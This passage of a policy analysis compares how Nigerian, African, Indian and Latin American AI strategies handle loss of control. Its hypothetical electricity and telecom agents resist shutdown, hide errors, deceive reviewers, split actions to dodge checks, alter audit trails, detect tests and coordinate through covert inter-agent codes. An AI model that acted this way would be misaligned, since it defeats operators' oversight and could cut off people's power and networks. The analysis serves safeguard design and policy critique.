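Only six risks go through these stages: a funding shortfall, a lack of skilled workers, ethical concerns, data breaches, slow adoption by the private sector and rapid technological change. The drafters had started with what AI might do to Nigerians, but here they considered what might go wrong for AI policy. These stages leave out existential risk, misaligned goals and the arms race, and the draft offers no mitigation for any of them.

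### A runaway agent in Nigeria's framework

Suppose a Nigerian electricity company lets a foreign-built AI agent balance the load on its network. The agent makes a serious error, hides it from the operators and blocks their attempts to shut it down. Several states lose power for weeks, and hospitals and water pumps fail. This would be a catastrophic loss of control, though the country could eventually recover.

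An official using Nigeria's draft could file the case under "Goal alignment risk", "Dependence on AI", "Unintended Consequences", "Resiliency and reliability" or, arguably, "Existential Risks". These entries fall in different categories, and the draft has no rule for a case that belongs in several. The official would probably still find a place for the case, but would not find one in Kenya's strategy or the African Union's.

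Scoring the blackout is harder. It would deserve a 5 for impact, but so might mass unemployment, and an event a hundred times worse could score no higher. If the official considered the blackout very unlikely, it might get a 1 for probability. The draft does not explain how to combine the two scores. Many organisations multiply them, which would give the blackout 5 out of 25. Slow adoption of AI by the private sector, which the draft rates medium on both counts, would get 9 if medium means 3, and would therefore rank above a blackout lasting weeks.

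The case would then not enter the process that leads to action, because a blackout is not a problem in implementing a strategy. Public distrust after the blackout might qualify. The draft defines "ethical concerns" as public distrust of AI over issues such as bias and privacy, and rates them "extreme", the highest rating it gives to any of the six risks. Its remedies are ethical principles, clear regulation and campaigns to promote trust in AI. Clear regulation might help if it required the company to keep a manual override, but a campaign to promote trust would be an inappropriate response to a blackout caused by an AI agent.

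The drafters wanted officials to use the last stage to monitor trends continuously and update the plan as AI changed. A review in 2027 could therefore add runaway agents as a seventh risk without changing the framework, although someone would first have to decide that protecting the public counts as part of the strategy's success.

Misuse is covered less well. If a foreign chatbot guided someone in Lagos through making a dangerous pathogen, the official would find no entry on weapons except the unexplained arms race, and "Unintended Consequences" is a poor fit for harm that the user intended. Biological misuse is therefore scored "absent". Cyberattack has an entry, but the mitigation plan covers only the theft of data from AI projects, so attacks that use AI are scored only "named".

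### What Nigeria kept, and what binds anyone

The final strategy of September 2025 kept the framework's main categories. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), a summary of that version, describes a planned national risk management framework for economic, ethical, societal and technical risks. These are the draft's four categories with the last one renamed. The bibliography of the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) still lists the PwC, KPMG, McKinsey and NIST works that the draft's risk chapter drew on. The final version probably keeps the list of risks in some form, but the OECD's summary mentions neither existential risk nor misaligned goals. The score of "Named" is therefore firm for the draft but provisional for the final version.

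The final strategy also cites the Bletchley Declaration, which Nigeria signed in 2023, so its drafters knew that governments were discussing frontier AI. The ministry thanks roughly 150 contributors, including seven from Huawei and five each from Meta and Microsoft. Companies that build advanced models were well placed to explain the dangers, but they also had a commercial interest in selling their products.

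The 2024 draft allocated no money to any of this. Its implementation plan has four headings, including one on funding, with no text under them. The final strategy plans an independent regulator as well as the ethics group. In August 2026, Buza and Taha still described the ethics group as a body the government aimed to establish. The National AI Trust, a separate body of ten AI experts and ministers, has existed since February 2025.

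Several bills would go further. One would create a National AI Commission, another a National AI Regulatory Authority, and a third a general framework for developing and deploying AI. According to Buza and Taha, none of the three singles out frontier models or catastrophic harm. A bill from Nigeria's National Assembly has sections on enforcement orders and annual impact reports for AI systems. Such powers could help against a dangerous system if it were running in Nigeria and the regulator knew about it.

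A data protection directive comes closer to a duty to switch off a dangerous system than anything in the draft strategy. Buza and Taha describe the directive, which has been in effect since September 2025 and applies to organisations that handle personal data. Those that deploy AI must test it in low-risk settings, monitor it afterwards, and stop using it if they cannot adequately reduce the risks. The electricity company in the example would presumably hold its customers' data and might have to comply. But the directive exists to protect privacy, and an organisation can comply with the duty to stop only if it is able to stop using the system.

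Since February 2025, Nigeria's federal bodies have also needed approval from the National Information Technology Development Agency to buy AI-enabled systems worth 10 million naira or more. Before a purchase, the agency can ask whether operators could override the system, though it may not do so. Free chatbots would not need approval because they fall below the threshold.

### Rwanda and South Africa

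Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy seven months before the Bletchley summit. Kenya's strategy, which reviews several African policies, describes Rwanda's as a roadmap for gaining the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks. The description quotes Rwanda's ambition to become a "leading African Innovation Hub" but names no specific risks. Mitigating risk is a common aim in AI policies and could mean anything from correcting biased data to preparing for a pandemic started with the help of AI.

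Iluobe and Selvan rate the prominence of safety as medium to high in Rwanda's policy and medium in its leaders' speeches. The gap is wider for Nigeria, where they rate it high in the strategy and medium in leaders' speeches. One plausible reason is that specialists write much of a strategy, while a minister at a conference is usually trying to attract investors.

South Africa reverses the pattern, with a medium rating for its policy document and a medium-to-high one for speeches. Iluobe and Selvan also describe the tone of its policy as "cautious", a label they otherwise give only to Morocco. They do not identify the South African document they rated. This omission matters here because the government had not adopted a policy, and a framework may differ considerably from any draft that follows it.

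These ratings cannot be used to place either country on the four-step scale. Iluobe and Selvan use "safety" to cover ethical, governance and risk management concerns, so a policy could earn a high rating just for how it addresses privacy and bias. They also quote no passage from either country's text that could be scored.

### Morocco's reputation for caution

Iluobe and Selvan write that Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, both in its policy framework and in public statements. If they are right, Morocco's government should be the most likely in Africa to take loss of control seriously.

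The claim rests on a table of ratings. Among the speeches studied from ten countries, Morocco's are the only ones rated high for safety and the only ones rated below high for emphasis on development. This is decent evidence that Moroccan officials sound more cautious than their neighbours when they talk about AI.

Morocco's high rating is weak evidence of concern about advanced AI in particular. Iluobe and Selvan do not quote or cite any Moroccan speech or document. The rating could reflect concern about deepfakes, biased algorithms or personal data, all of which count as safety in their scheme. Morocco gets the same high rating as Nigeria for its written policy, so only the speeches set it apart. The study also left out some material because of language and translation problems, which could easily affect Morocco because its government works mainly in Arabic and French.

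The paper's own conclusion makes it harder to accept the claim that Morocco's framework emphasises the risks of advanced AI. It states that African policy frameworks seem to give "no attention at all" to longer-term structural risks, namely the concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Both statements can be true only if Morocco's framework emphasises some other risk of advanced AI.

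So far, Morocco leads only in tone. It would reach "explained", a step above Nigeria's draft, if even one passage in the Morocco AI 2030 roadmap or a minister's speech described an AI system that people cannot correct or stop, but no one has yet produced such a passage.

| Country | Main text and status | Nearest approach to severe risk | Loss of control on the four-step scale | Safety rating from Iluobe and Selvan (text / speeches) |
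|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Strategy for 2025–2030; further policy in public consultation in July 2026 | Task force on AI threats; planned risk and safety institute with no stated mandate | Absent | Medium-high / medium-high |
| Nigeria | Final strategy for 2025–2029 replaced the 2024 draft | "Existential Risks" and "Goal alignment risk" in the draft's list of 25 | Named in the draft; provisional for the final text | High / medium |
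| Rwanda | Policy of April 2023 | General aim of mitigating risk | Not placed; ratings only | Medium-high / medium |
| South Africa | Policy framework of 2024; no adopted policy by July 2026 | Cautious tone | Not placed; ratings only | Medium / medium-high |
| Morocco | Morocco AI 2030 roadmap | Reported emphasis on the risks of advanced AI, without quotations | Not placed; ratings only | High / high |

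## India's AI governance guidelines

India's guidelines of November 2025 go further on loss of control than any of the African texts. They list it as one of six categories of AI risk, discuss it under its own heading and propose safeguards. But the discussion takes up three paragraphs in a document of about sixty pages, most of which favours fast adoption and light regulation, and the guidelines do not make anyone in particular responsible for the safeguards.

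### Six categories of risk

MeitY's drafting committee listed the categories, mostly with examples, in a section on risk mitigation:

- Malicious uses include deepfakes, "trojan" attacks using AI tools, the poisoning of models or data, and inputs designed to fool AI systems in critical infrastructure.
- Bias and discrimination include job decisions based on inaccurate data, which can cost people their livelihoods.
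- Transparency failures include developing a system with someone's personal data without their consent.
- Systemic risks include disruptions to the AI value chain from market concentration, geopolitical instability and changes in regulation.
- Loss of control over AI systems "could disrupt public order and safety".
- National security risks include disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

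Loss of control is the only category without an example, so it is unclear how severe an event the committee had in mind. Disrupting public order sounds serious but recoverable, which is closer to what Stix and colleagues call "bounded" loss of control than to the permanent kind they call "strict".

A ten-point overview near the front of the guidelines lists five of the six risk categories, omitting loss of control. The committee did not rank the categories by severity. It recommended that India develop its own framework for assessing and classifying risks, based on evidence of harm. None of the categories covers biological weapons, so biological misuse scores "absent", as it does for the African Union, Kenya and Nigeria's draft.

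### Five safeguards, and a system that resists them

Under the heading "Mitigating Loss of Control", the committee gave one cause, that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict. It did not discuss systems that pursue the wrong goal or resist correction. Its safeguards look quite different depending on which kind of failure they have to handle.

Suppose an Indian mobile company lets an AI agent install software and reroute traffic across its network. In the easy case, the agent misreads a fault and prepares to switch off every mobile tower in Pune. In the hard case, a highly capable agent has acquired a goal its operators would reject, so it has reason to hide what it is doing.

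The committee wanted people to review AI outputs at critical decision points, "where appropriate", and to be able to override them before they cause harm. An engineer who reads an agent's plan and sees that it would cut off a city can cancel it. But a more capable agent could mislead her by describing the shutdown as routine maintenance, or avoid review by splitting it into steps too small to count as critical decisions. The glossary also defines "human in the loop" loosely, as human expertise that improves a system's performance and reliability. Engineers who corrected an agent's training data would meet that definition even if they had no power to stop it.

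The committee gave high-speed algorithmic trading as an example of a system that acts too fast for human review. For such systems, it said only that circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system "should be considered". On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. The mobile operator could have a rule that blocks any change affecting more than 5% of its masts within an hour. This is probably the best of the five safeguards against a deceptive agent, because the rule works whatever the agent's motives and whatever it tells the engineers. However, it fails if the agent has the access rights to change the rule, and it doesn't catch damage that builds up slowly below the limit.

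Regular monitoring and testing would catch an agent that got worse after a software update. They are much less useful if the agent can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The international safety report and Uuk and colleagues' audit differ on how well models can do this, so the operator could not safely assume that an agent that did well in tests would also behave well on the live network.

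Audit trails are records of what a system did and when. Investigators could use them to trace the fault behind an accident and prevent a repeat, but they mostly help after the damage is done. A capable agent might also alter the records if it had write access to them. Storing them where the agent can't change them would be an easy fix, though the committee left such details to others.

Reporting protocols, the fifth safeguard, would let an operator whose agent fails warn others that use the same agent. Someone has to notice the failure first, and the warning comes too late for the first victim, but it could still matter a great deal if fifty companies were running the same agent.

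An agent would find it harder to get past all five safeguards than any one of them. The bigger omission is what to do when they fail. The committee called for "appropriate" interventions, "whether human or otherwise", but did not mention isolating a system, keeping a manual fallback or deciding who could order a shutdown. Yet its source for the risk of losing control is a July 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, titled *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

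### Agents with "covert protocols"

The committee came closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk in an earlier passage on foresight. It noted that AI agents were showing new abilities, such as directing their own actions and working with other agents, and that governments might need to rethink their approach. It said advanced systems might create "covert protocols" or collaborate in ways that amplify security concerns, spread disinformation and "cause disruptive loss of control".

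A covert protocol is presumably a private code between AI systems. The mobile operator's agent and an equipment supplier's agent might exchange messages that look to an engineer like ordinary maintenance notes, but use the choice of words to coordinate something else. This danger is much more specific than unpredictability, and it involves AI systems hiding things from people.

The committee again proposed monitoring standards, audit trails and human review. An audit trail would preserve every message between the two agents, but the messages would look innocent. Engineers would have a better chance of detecting coordination by watching for its effects, such as both agents changing their settings at the same moment, or of preventing it by limiting which agents can communicate.

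The committee also recommended foresight research and simulation exercises, which could expose such weaknesses before they cause an accident. It wanted these "as the ecosystem in India matures", and its action plan puts horizon-scanning and scenario planning in the long term, which is late for work meant to give warning. The guidelines' introduction mentions experts who expect AI to outperform people in communication, scientific research and creative work within a decade, citing *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a January 2024 survey by Katja Grace, Harlan Stewart and colleagues. The committee asked what such progress would mean for governance if it were "a real possibility", but most of the document deals with problems that already exist.

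### When loss of control entered the text

In 2023, the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee that included Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote an earlier version of the guidelines, a draft report that the ministry published for comment in January 2025. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025, it appointed a new drafting committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review them and write the final text.

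Two others from the subcommittee joined: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology group iSPIRT. The rest were mainly officials from the electronics ministry, the telecommunications department and the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, but they also included Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and Amlan Mohanty, a policy researcher.

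*India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report on the launch, calls the final version "a significantly changed revision" of the January consultation draft. The passage on loss of control, at least in its present form, was probably one of the changes. It cites a RAND report published on 30 July 2025, six months after the draft, so the new committee must have added that citation.

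The category may be older. The committee cited a November 2024 Carnegie India paper by Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu for the six categories. The January drafters could have used that paper, and they may have covered loss of control more briefly or in other words. The dates do show that the drafters were still working on this part of the text between July and November 2025, when they could have dropped it.

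### Innovation over restraint

The guidelines rest on seven principles, called "sutras", which the committee adapted from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Under the principle "People First", humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible", which supports the safeguards. Another principle, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, "all other things being equal".

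The guidelines likewise advise regulators to give priority to cases that involve "real and present harm" or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they consider them necessary. The committee also preferred that existing regulators, such as the central bank for finance, regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

None of this formally contradicts the passage on loss of control. If there is a risk of catastrophe, other things are not equal. A threat to life counts even if nobody has died yet, and a regulator can require a licence if it shows that one is needed. The two positions are easy to reconcile in simple cases, such as a rule that a mobile operator must be able to override its AI agent. That rule costs little and needs no licence. It might also speed up adoption, since the committee argued that people won't use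 AI at scale without trust.

Regulating only uses works less well in the hard case, where the risk comes from the model itself. India's telecoms regulator could tell an operator to keep a manual override, but this approach gives no regulator a clear reason to examine how a developer in California trained the model or whether the model deceives its testers. If a failure might be irreversible, a check before release is far more useful than a penalty afterwards, but the committee told regulators to avoid requiring approval before release.

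The committee had a reasonable case for avoiding a licence requirement. When it wrote the guidelines, the IndiaAI Mission was supporting only four start-ups to build foundation models (large models trained for general use) and paying up to a quarter of their computing costs. A licence would have burdened these companies first, while the leading foreign developers could have threatened to withhold their products. But this is an argument against India checking models itself, and the guidelines don't propose relying on other governments' checks or asking foreign developers for their test results on loss of control. The closest they come is recommending that anyone developing or deploying AI in India publish reports on the risk of harm there.

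### Which laws would apply

An annex illustrates the committee's reliance on existing law with seven harms and the statutes that cover them:

| Harm | Main statutes the committee lists |
|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual images of children | Information technology, criminal and child protection laws |
| Impersonation with deepfakes | Criminal code and information technology law |
| Training on personal data without consent | Data protection and information technology laws |
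| Misleading advertisements for AI services | Consumer protection law |
| Use of copyright material without permission | Copyright law |
| Distorting markets through algorithmic trading | Securities and banking laws |
| Discrimination by recruitment tools | Laws on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste |

The list of seven cases doesn't include loss of control. The list is only illustrative, so the omission doesn't prove that no law applies. But an example would have helped most for this risk, because in nearly all of the seven cases the law punishes a person or company for doing something wrong with AI, whereas a company that loses control of an AI system may not have intended any of what happened.

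A more useful annex covers existing cybersecurity rules. Directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Separate rules from 2014 require safeguards, monitoring and incident response for critical information infrastructure. The committee considered these requirements relevant to AI in areas such as energy and telecoms. If it is right, two of its five safeguards, audit trails and reporting, already have some legal force.

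The reporting rules would apply to a runaway agent only if its actions count as a cybersecurity incident. This is unclear because the operator installed the agent and gave it access to the network, so nobody has broken in. A cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting it anyway, and the ministry could settle the question with a one-sentence clarification. The African Union's definition of safety has the same weakness.

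The approach to enforcement also suits small, repeated harms better than rare, large ones. The central bank's committee had recommended a "tolerant" stance in finance towards first-time or one-off failures. The guidelines note this advice but put the rule of law first. Tolerance makes no sense for an irreversible failure, though it does for a chatbot that misquotes an interest rate, since the bank can correct the error and compensate the customer.

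### A national database of AI incidents

Since the committee wanted policy to follow evidence of harm, it proposed a national database to collect that evidence. Regulators and other authorised bodies could run smaller databases that feed into it, using a common format. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report incidents, and analysts would look for patterns. The committee wanted reporting to be confidential and free from the threat of penalties, because companies would otherwise have good reason not to report.

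The database could also hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee suggested that law enforcement agencies work with the IndiaAI Safety Institute and a new expert committee to turn incident reports into risk frameworks for telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

The guidelines contain two definitions of an incident, and the difference matters for loss of control. The main text uses the OECD's definition, which requires that an AI system has led to a specific harm, such as injury or disruption of infrastructure. The glossary covers any event in which a system malfunctions or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm". If the mobile operator's agent disabled its monitoring software and an engineer restored it ten minutes later, only the glossary's definition would cover the event. Almost all the evidence on loss of control so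 far comes from near misses and laboratory tests, so a database built on the OECD's definition would contain little about it until serious harm occurred.

The action plan puts preparation for the database in the short term and its launch in the medium term, but gives no dates for either. The telecoms sector is somewhat ahead, since its engineering standards body had already published a draft format for incident records.

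### Three bodies and their work so far

The committee divided the central work among three bodies. The AI Governance Group would be a small, permanent group of ministries and regulators under the Principal Scientific Adviser that coordinated policy and studied emerging risks. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new AI capabilities, gaps in regulation and developments abroad. The existing IndiaAI Safety Institute would test AI systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes.

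The institute is the obvious body to work on loss of control, but the committee's list of its functions doesn't include this work. The committee wants the institute's forecasting research to cover the potential impact of AI, online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition, and wants it to promote tools that deal with bias, fairness and explainability. The institute could test models for deception under its general duty to evaluate AI systems for risks, but with limited staff it would more likely start with the listed subjects.

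The committee made a recommendation to "require human oversight and other safeguards" against loss of control, especially in critical infrastructure, but didn't specify who should do so or how. The action plan has no matching item. Loss of control therefore scores "explained" on the four-step scale, one step above its score in Nigeria's draft. It would reach "acted on" if the ministry assigned this recommendation to a named regulator.

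In a February 2026 summary of the guidelines, MeitY still listed the governance group and the expert committee as recommendations. By late April, an Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group had been formed, according to Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. This is probably the proposed governance group under a longer name. It was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. That would bring model developers directly under the law, which the drafting committee had been reluctant to do. It is unclear whether the expert committee has started work.

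The institute's record is also hard to establish. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, wrote in the guidelines' foreword that the IndiaAI Mission had already set it up, but the ministry's February summary lists it among the new institutions the guidelines recommend. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article from 1 October, warns that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world. The headline makes sense only if its writer thought the existing institute fell well short of a real one.

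A week later, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks for AI, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The guidelines had asked for resources for the AI Safety Institute's work, including developing benchmarks. Neither article shows that the institute has been idle, since it may have unpublished work. But the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer urged at the same time that India seek a say in how others regulate AI, and it would be in a stronger position to do so if it had test results to show.

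### Official statements since the launch

Officials have rarely mentioned loss of control when presenting the guidelines. At the launch, the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, summed up their spirit as "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The government's December 2025 statement (Press Information Bureau, 2025) gives bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of risk. These harms are real and the most likely to affect an MP's constituents, but a reader of the statement would not learn that the guidelines also cover loss of control.

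The ministry's February summary, prepared for the New Delhi summit that month, includes loss of control among the risks. It also changes the original wording in two places. The recommendation to "require" human oversight in critical sectors becomes "mandating" it, which sounds slightly firmer. However, the original called for humans to have "final control" over AI systems as far as possible, while the summary calls for "meaningful control" wherever possible. Final control means that a person's decision prevails, but meaningful control could mean much less. The summary is a plain-language digest, so the changes may be accidental, and neither creates a duty.

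At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, still named human oversight as a foundation of responsible governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He presented the guidelines as a way to achieve inclusive growth "without stifling innovation".

The larger change in 2026 concerned legislation. In July, Krishnan acknowledged that India might need a dedicated AI law as the risks evolved (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the time had come for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. The subjects he named were safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and skills (The New Indian Express, 2026, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety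 and deepfakes key focus*). He wanted industry to take "the primary responsibility" for dealing with the risks.

Two weeks later Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He also called for human oversight across AI systems and for countries with leading AI industries to share evaluation principles. Less than a year earlier, the government had told parliament that a single AI law was unnecessary at that stage.

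The consultation paper was still delayed on 6 December 2026, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which connects the delay with worldwide concern over AI and encryption. The subjects Vaishnaw listed in October did not include AI systems that people cannot stop. If the ministry is now rewriting the paper with the most advanced models in mind, it could add them and decide which regulator would have to enforce the safeguards its committee proposed.

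## The Santiago, Cartagena, Montevideo and Santo Domingo declarations

Latin American and Caribbean ministers issued four joint declarations on AI between October 2023 and June 2026, and none appears to mention loss of control, a risk to which India's drafting committee gave its own heading. The ministers in Santiago came closest when they called on states to prepare for situations nobody had yet imagined. At later meetings, ministers turned to practical cooperation, and disinformation is the only form of misuse they have organised against.

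UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, sponsored three of the four meetings as a series. Colombia organised the other one, in Cartagena.

### Santiago: scenarios nobody had thought of

The declaration does not list its signatories, but Portus' *La Inteligencia Artificial (IA) en los puertos de América Latina* (2023) names the twenty governments at the meeting: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela.

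The ministers' *Declaración de Santiago* states that certain applications of AI pose risks to human rights. It describes fear and uncertainty about work, privacy, democracy, the running of the state and new inequalities, and warns that AI without safeguards could reinforce discrimination and widen the gaps between countries.

The tenth paragraph, which mentions scenarios not yet thought of, is much more open. In it, the ministers compared AI with earlier technologies and accepted that the rights and rules these scenarios will require are also unknown. They therefore wanted states to anticipate developments using the best available evidence, analyse possible scenarios with scientists, and inform the public. They called these tasks "imperativos ineludibles" (inescapable imperatives). They also wanted their review of possible new laws to consider *ex ante* regulation, which applies before harm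 occurs.

An official could use the declaration to support both research and regulation. Suppose an adviser in Chile's science ministry wants to study what would happen if an AI agent running part of the power grid resisted shutdown. She could cite the tenth paragraph as her mandate and the international safety report as her evidence. If the study found a serious danger, she could cite the passage on *ex ante* regulation to argue for testing such agents before companies install them, and nothing in the declaration would contradict her.

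But a colleague who would rather spend the money on job losses could cite a more specific passage, in which the ministers made monitoring AI's effects on workers a priority. The wording on unforeseen dangers covers all of them, so it doesn't favour any particular one. The ministers also didn't assign anyone to analyse scenarios, and their review of possible laws was to balance controlling risks against innovation.

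The ministers also linked risk to particular applications of AI, which leaves the same gap as India's preference for regulating uses rather than models. The declaration asks companies that design AI to look for adverse effects and prevent or repair them, but only in line with each country's own laws, so a government without a relevant law would have little to enforce.

The ministers wanted states to secure "una convivencia pacífica con las tecnologías" (a peaceful coexistence with technologies). This is probably a figure of speech rather than a reference to rogue AI, because the rest of the paragraph in the declaration is about research, public debate and strategies drawn up by multidisciplinary teams. Loss of control is rated "absent".

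The ministers saw the working group led by Chile as a step towards an intergovernmental AI council for the region. Chile was to call a meeting in the first half of 2024, and each country promised to appoint a contact person. The group was meant to strengthen regional capacity within the framework of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

### The researchers' Montevideo declaration

Two footnotes in the Santiago text cite a "Declaración de Montevideo" dated 10 March 2023, which researchers had presented at Khipu, a Latin American AI conference. More than 100 specialists from the region and elsewhere signed it, according to Mediabanco. It is separate from the declaration that ministers adopted in Montevideo in 2024.

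The researchers began with AI's productive potential and the risks of its "crecimiento irreflexivo", or unreflective growth, as quoted in El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia* (2023). According to a summary by Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, they wanted anyone deploying AI to assess and reduce its risks, using tools that detect stereotypes and deepening inequality, and they raised the effect on jobs. "Unreflective growth" could also describe a race to build ever more powerful models, but the proposals were not about that.

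The ministers borrowed from this social agenda. One footnote supports a call for Latin Americans to take part in AI research rather than only supply raw data and low-value annotation. The other supports a passage on respecting cultural differences without reinforcing stereotypes or deepening inequality. At least in these passages, the specialists whom the ministers cited had drawn their attention to inequality, which helps explain the declaration's priorities. But the ministers had also promised to consult scientists about scenarios that nobody had yet considered.

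### Cartagena: advanced models as a goal

Fourteen of the seventeen governments in Cartagena had also been in Santiago: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname and Uruguay. The other three were Curaçao, Guyana and Panama. Mexico was the most notable absentee. The Cartagena declaration belongs to the same regional process but was not a formal UNESCO summit declaration, according to the OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026).

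Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC, had planned for the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* to set out joint strategies for responding promptly to the challenges and risks of AI. The declaration includes very little of this, and its first fourteen commitments do not contain the word "riesgo" (risk). The ministers did say they wanted to avoid bias and discrimination, and they worried about gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity.

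The ministers used "segura" or "seguro", which can mean either safe or secure, five times, always in a list of adjectives. In one commitment, cooperation should allow countries to develop and deploy AI in a way that is "ética, segura, inclusiva, eficiente y dinámica". In another, countries should develop and use it in a way that is "ética, segura y responsable". The ministers never defined the word, and deleting it would not change what any government promised to do.

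The ministers presented advanced AI as something the region should build. They promised to exchange good practices for developing general-purpose and advanced models ("modelos de propósito general y avanzados") in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that reflect the region's cultures. This language is close to the definition of frontier AI, though a model could be advanced by regional standards and still be far behind the leading ones. The exchange could include ways to test these models for dangerous abilities, but the ministers did not ask for that.

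They also set no deadline or budget, created no new body, and left consolidating their efforts to the Montevideo summit two months later. The declaration records one reservation, from Cuba, which objected to a paragraph thanking international organisations on the grounds that some of them do not represent every country in the region.

### Montevideo: eleven products and no safety tests

Twenty countries took part in the Montevideo summit in October 2024, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024), but the declaration does not list them. The participants unanimously chose the Dominican Republic to host the next summit.

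In the *Declaration of Montevideo*, the ministers said that AI governance must take account of the region's special features in relation to "current and potential risks" at every stage of a system's life cycle. "Potential" risks could include dangers not yet seen outside a laboratory. The life cycle includes training, so a regulator could ask about dangerous abilities before a developer releases a model.

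However, the sentence is mainly about fitting governance to local social, economic and cultural conditions. The Spanish text, *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), is also more ambiguous than the translation, because "actuales y potenciales" comes after "opportunities, risks and adverse impacts" and could describe all three. The phrase may mean only that AI has effects now and will have more later. When the ministers were more specific about which risks to reduce, they emphasised risks to human rights.

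The plan they approved, the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), is a better guide to what they meant to do. It lists eleven products, most of them due within twelve months:

| Area | Products |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | Survey of AI rules in the region; method for designing regulation and supervising compliance; coordination against AI disinformation |
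| Skills and the future of work | AI literacy framework; workshops for government leaders |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchange and guide on women in AI; study of racism and discrimination in public security |
| Environment and climate | Guide to using AI for disaster resilience and conservation; study of AI's environmental risks |
| Infrastructure | Study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on training data |

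None of these products involves testing advanced models, reporting dangerous incidents, or preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. The guide to disaster resilience treats AI only as a tool for dealing with disasters. The roadmap mentions "advanced" AI twice, once because it uses a lot of electricity and once because the region needs more computing power to work with it.

Two of the roadmap's products could still have addressed severe risk. The method for designing regulation could have covered tests before release, and the workshops could have included a session on AI systems that resist shutdown. Either addition would have taken little effort. But the roadmap left the content to whoever prepared them, and neither product's description suggests that it would cover severe risk.

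A testing programme would have been much harder to include. The national contacts chose products partly based on whether they were feasible and technical assistance was available. The roadmap notes that the region has few computing centres. It relies on UNESCO and CAF for financial support but does not say how much they would provide.

The disinformation product is more concrete. National institutions were to form a subgroup, share what had worked, and develop joint measures, with a particular focus on elections. This puts AI disinformation at "acted on" on the four-step scale. The product addresses misuse at scale only partly, since a faked recording in a mayoral race is much smaller in scale than manipulation that harms very many people.

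Uruguay took over the working group from Chile. A year after its creation, the group still had to write its own terms of reference, and the ministers no longer mentioned the intergovernmental council it was supposed to prepare. The council would have been an obvious place for governments to discuss risks that no single country in the region could handle. The ministers also resolved to hold a summit every year, but the next one took place twenty months later.

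### Santo Domingo: a group and a playbook for disinformation

More than 20 countries took part in June 2026, but the OECD's summary, *Santo Domingo Declaration*, does not name them. The ministers kept the five areas from Montevideo in their new roadmap, which they presented as a move from planning to implementation. The roadmap's products include an online course on gender and AI, a regional standard for data infrastructure, and studies and workshops on computing infrastructure.

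The summary does not mention frontier models, AI agents or loss of control. The challenges it does mention include disinformation, unequal access to technology and AI's environmental impact. Loss of control therefore scores "absent", but only provisionally, because a summary could leave out a passing reference that would raise the score to "named". It is less likely to leave out a whole programme of work, since it includes something as small as an online course.

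The main additions are a Regional Group of Disinformation and AI Specialists and a playbook for responding rapidly to disinformation incidents. The group will bring together technical specialists, academics and international organisations to monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*.

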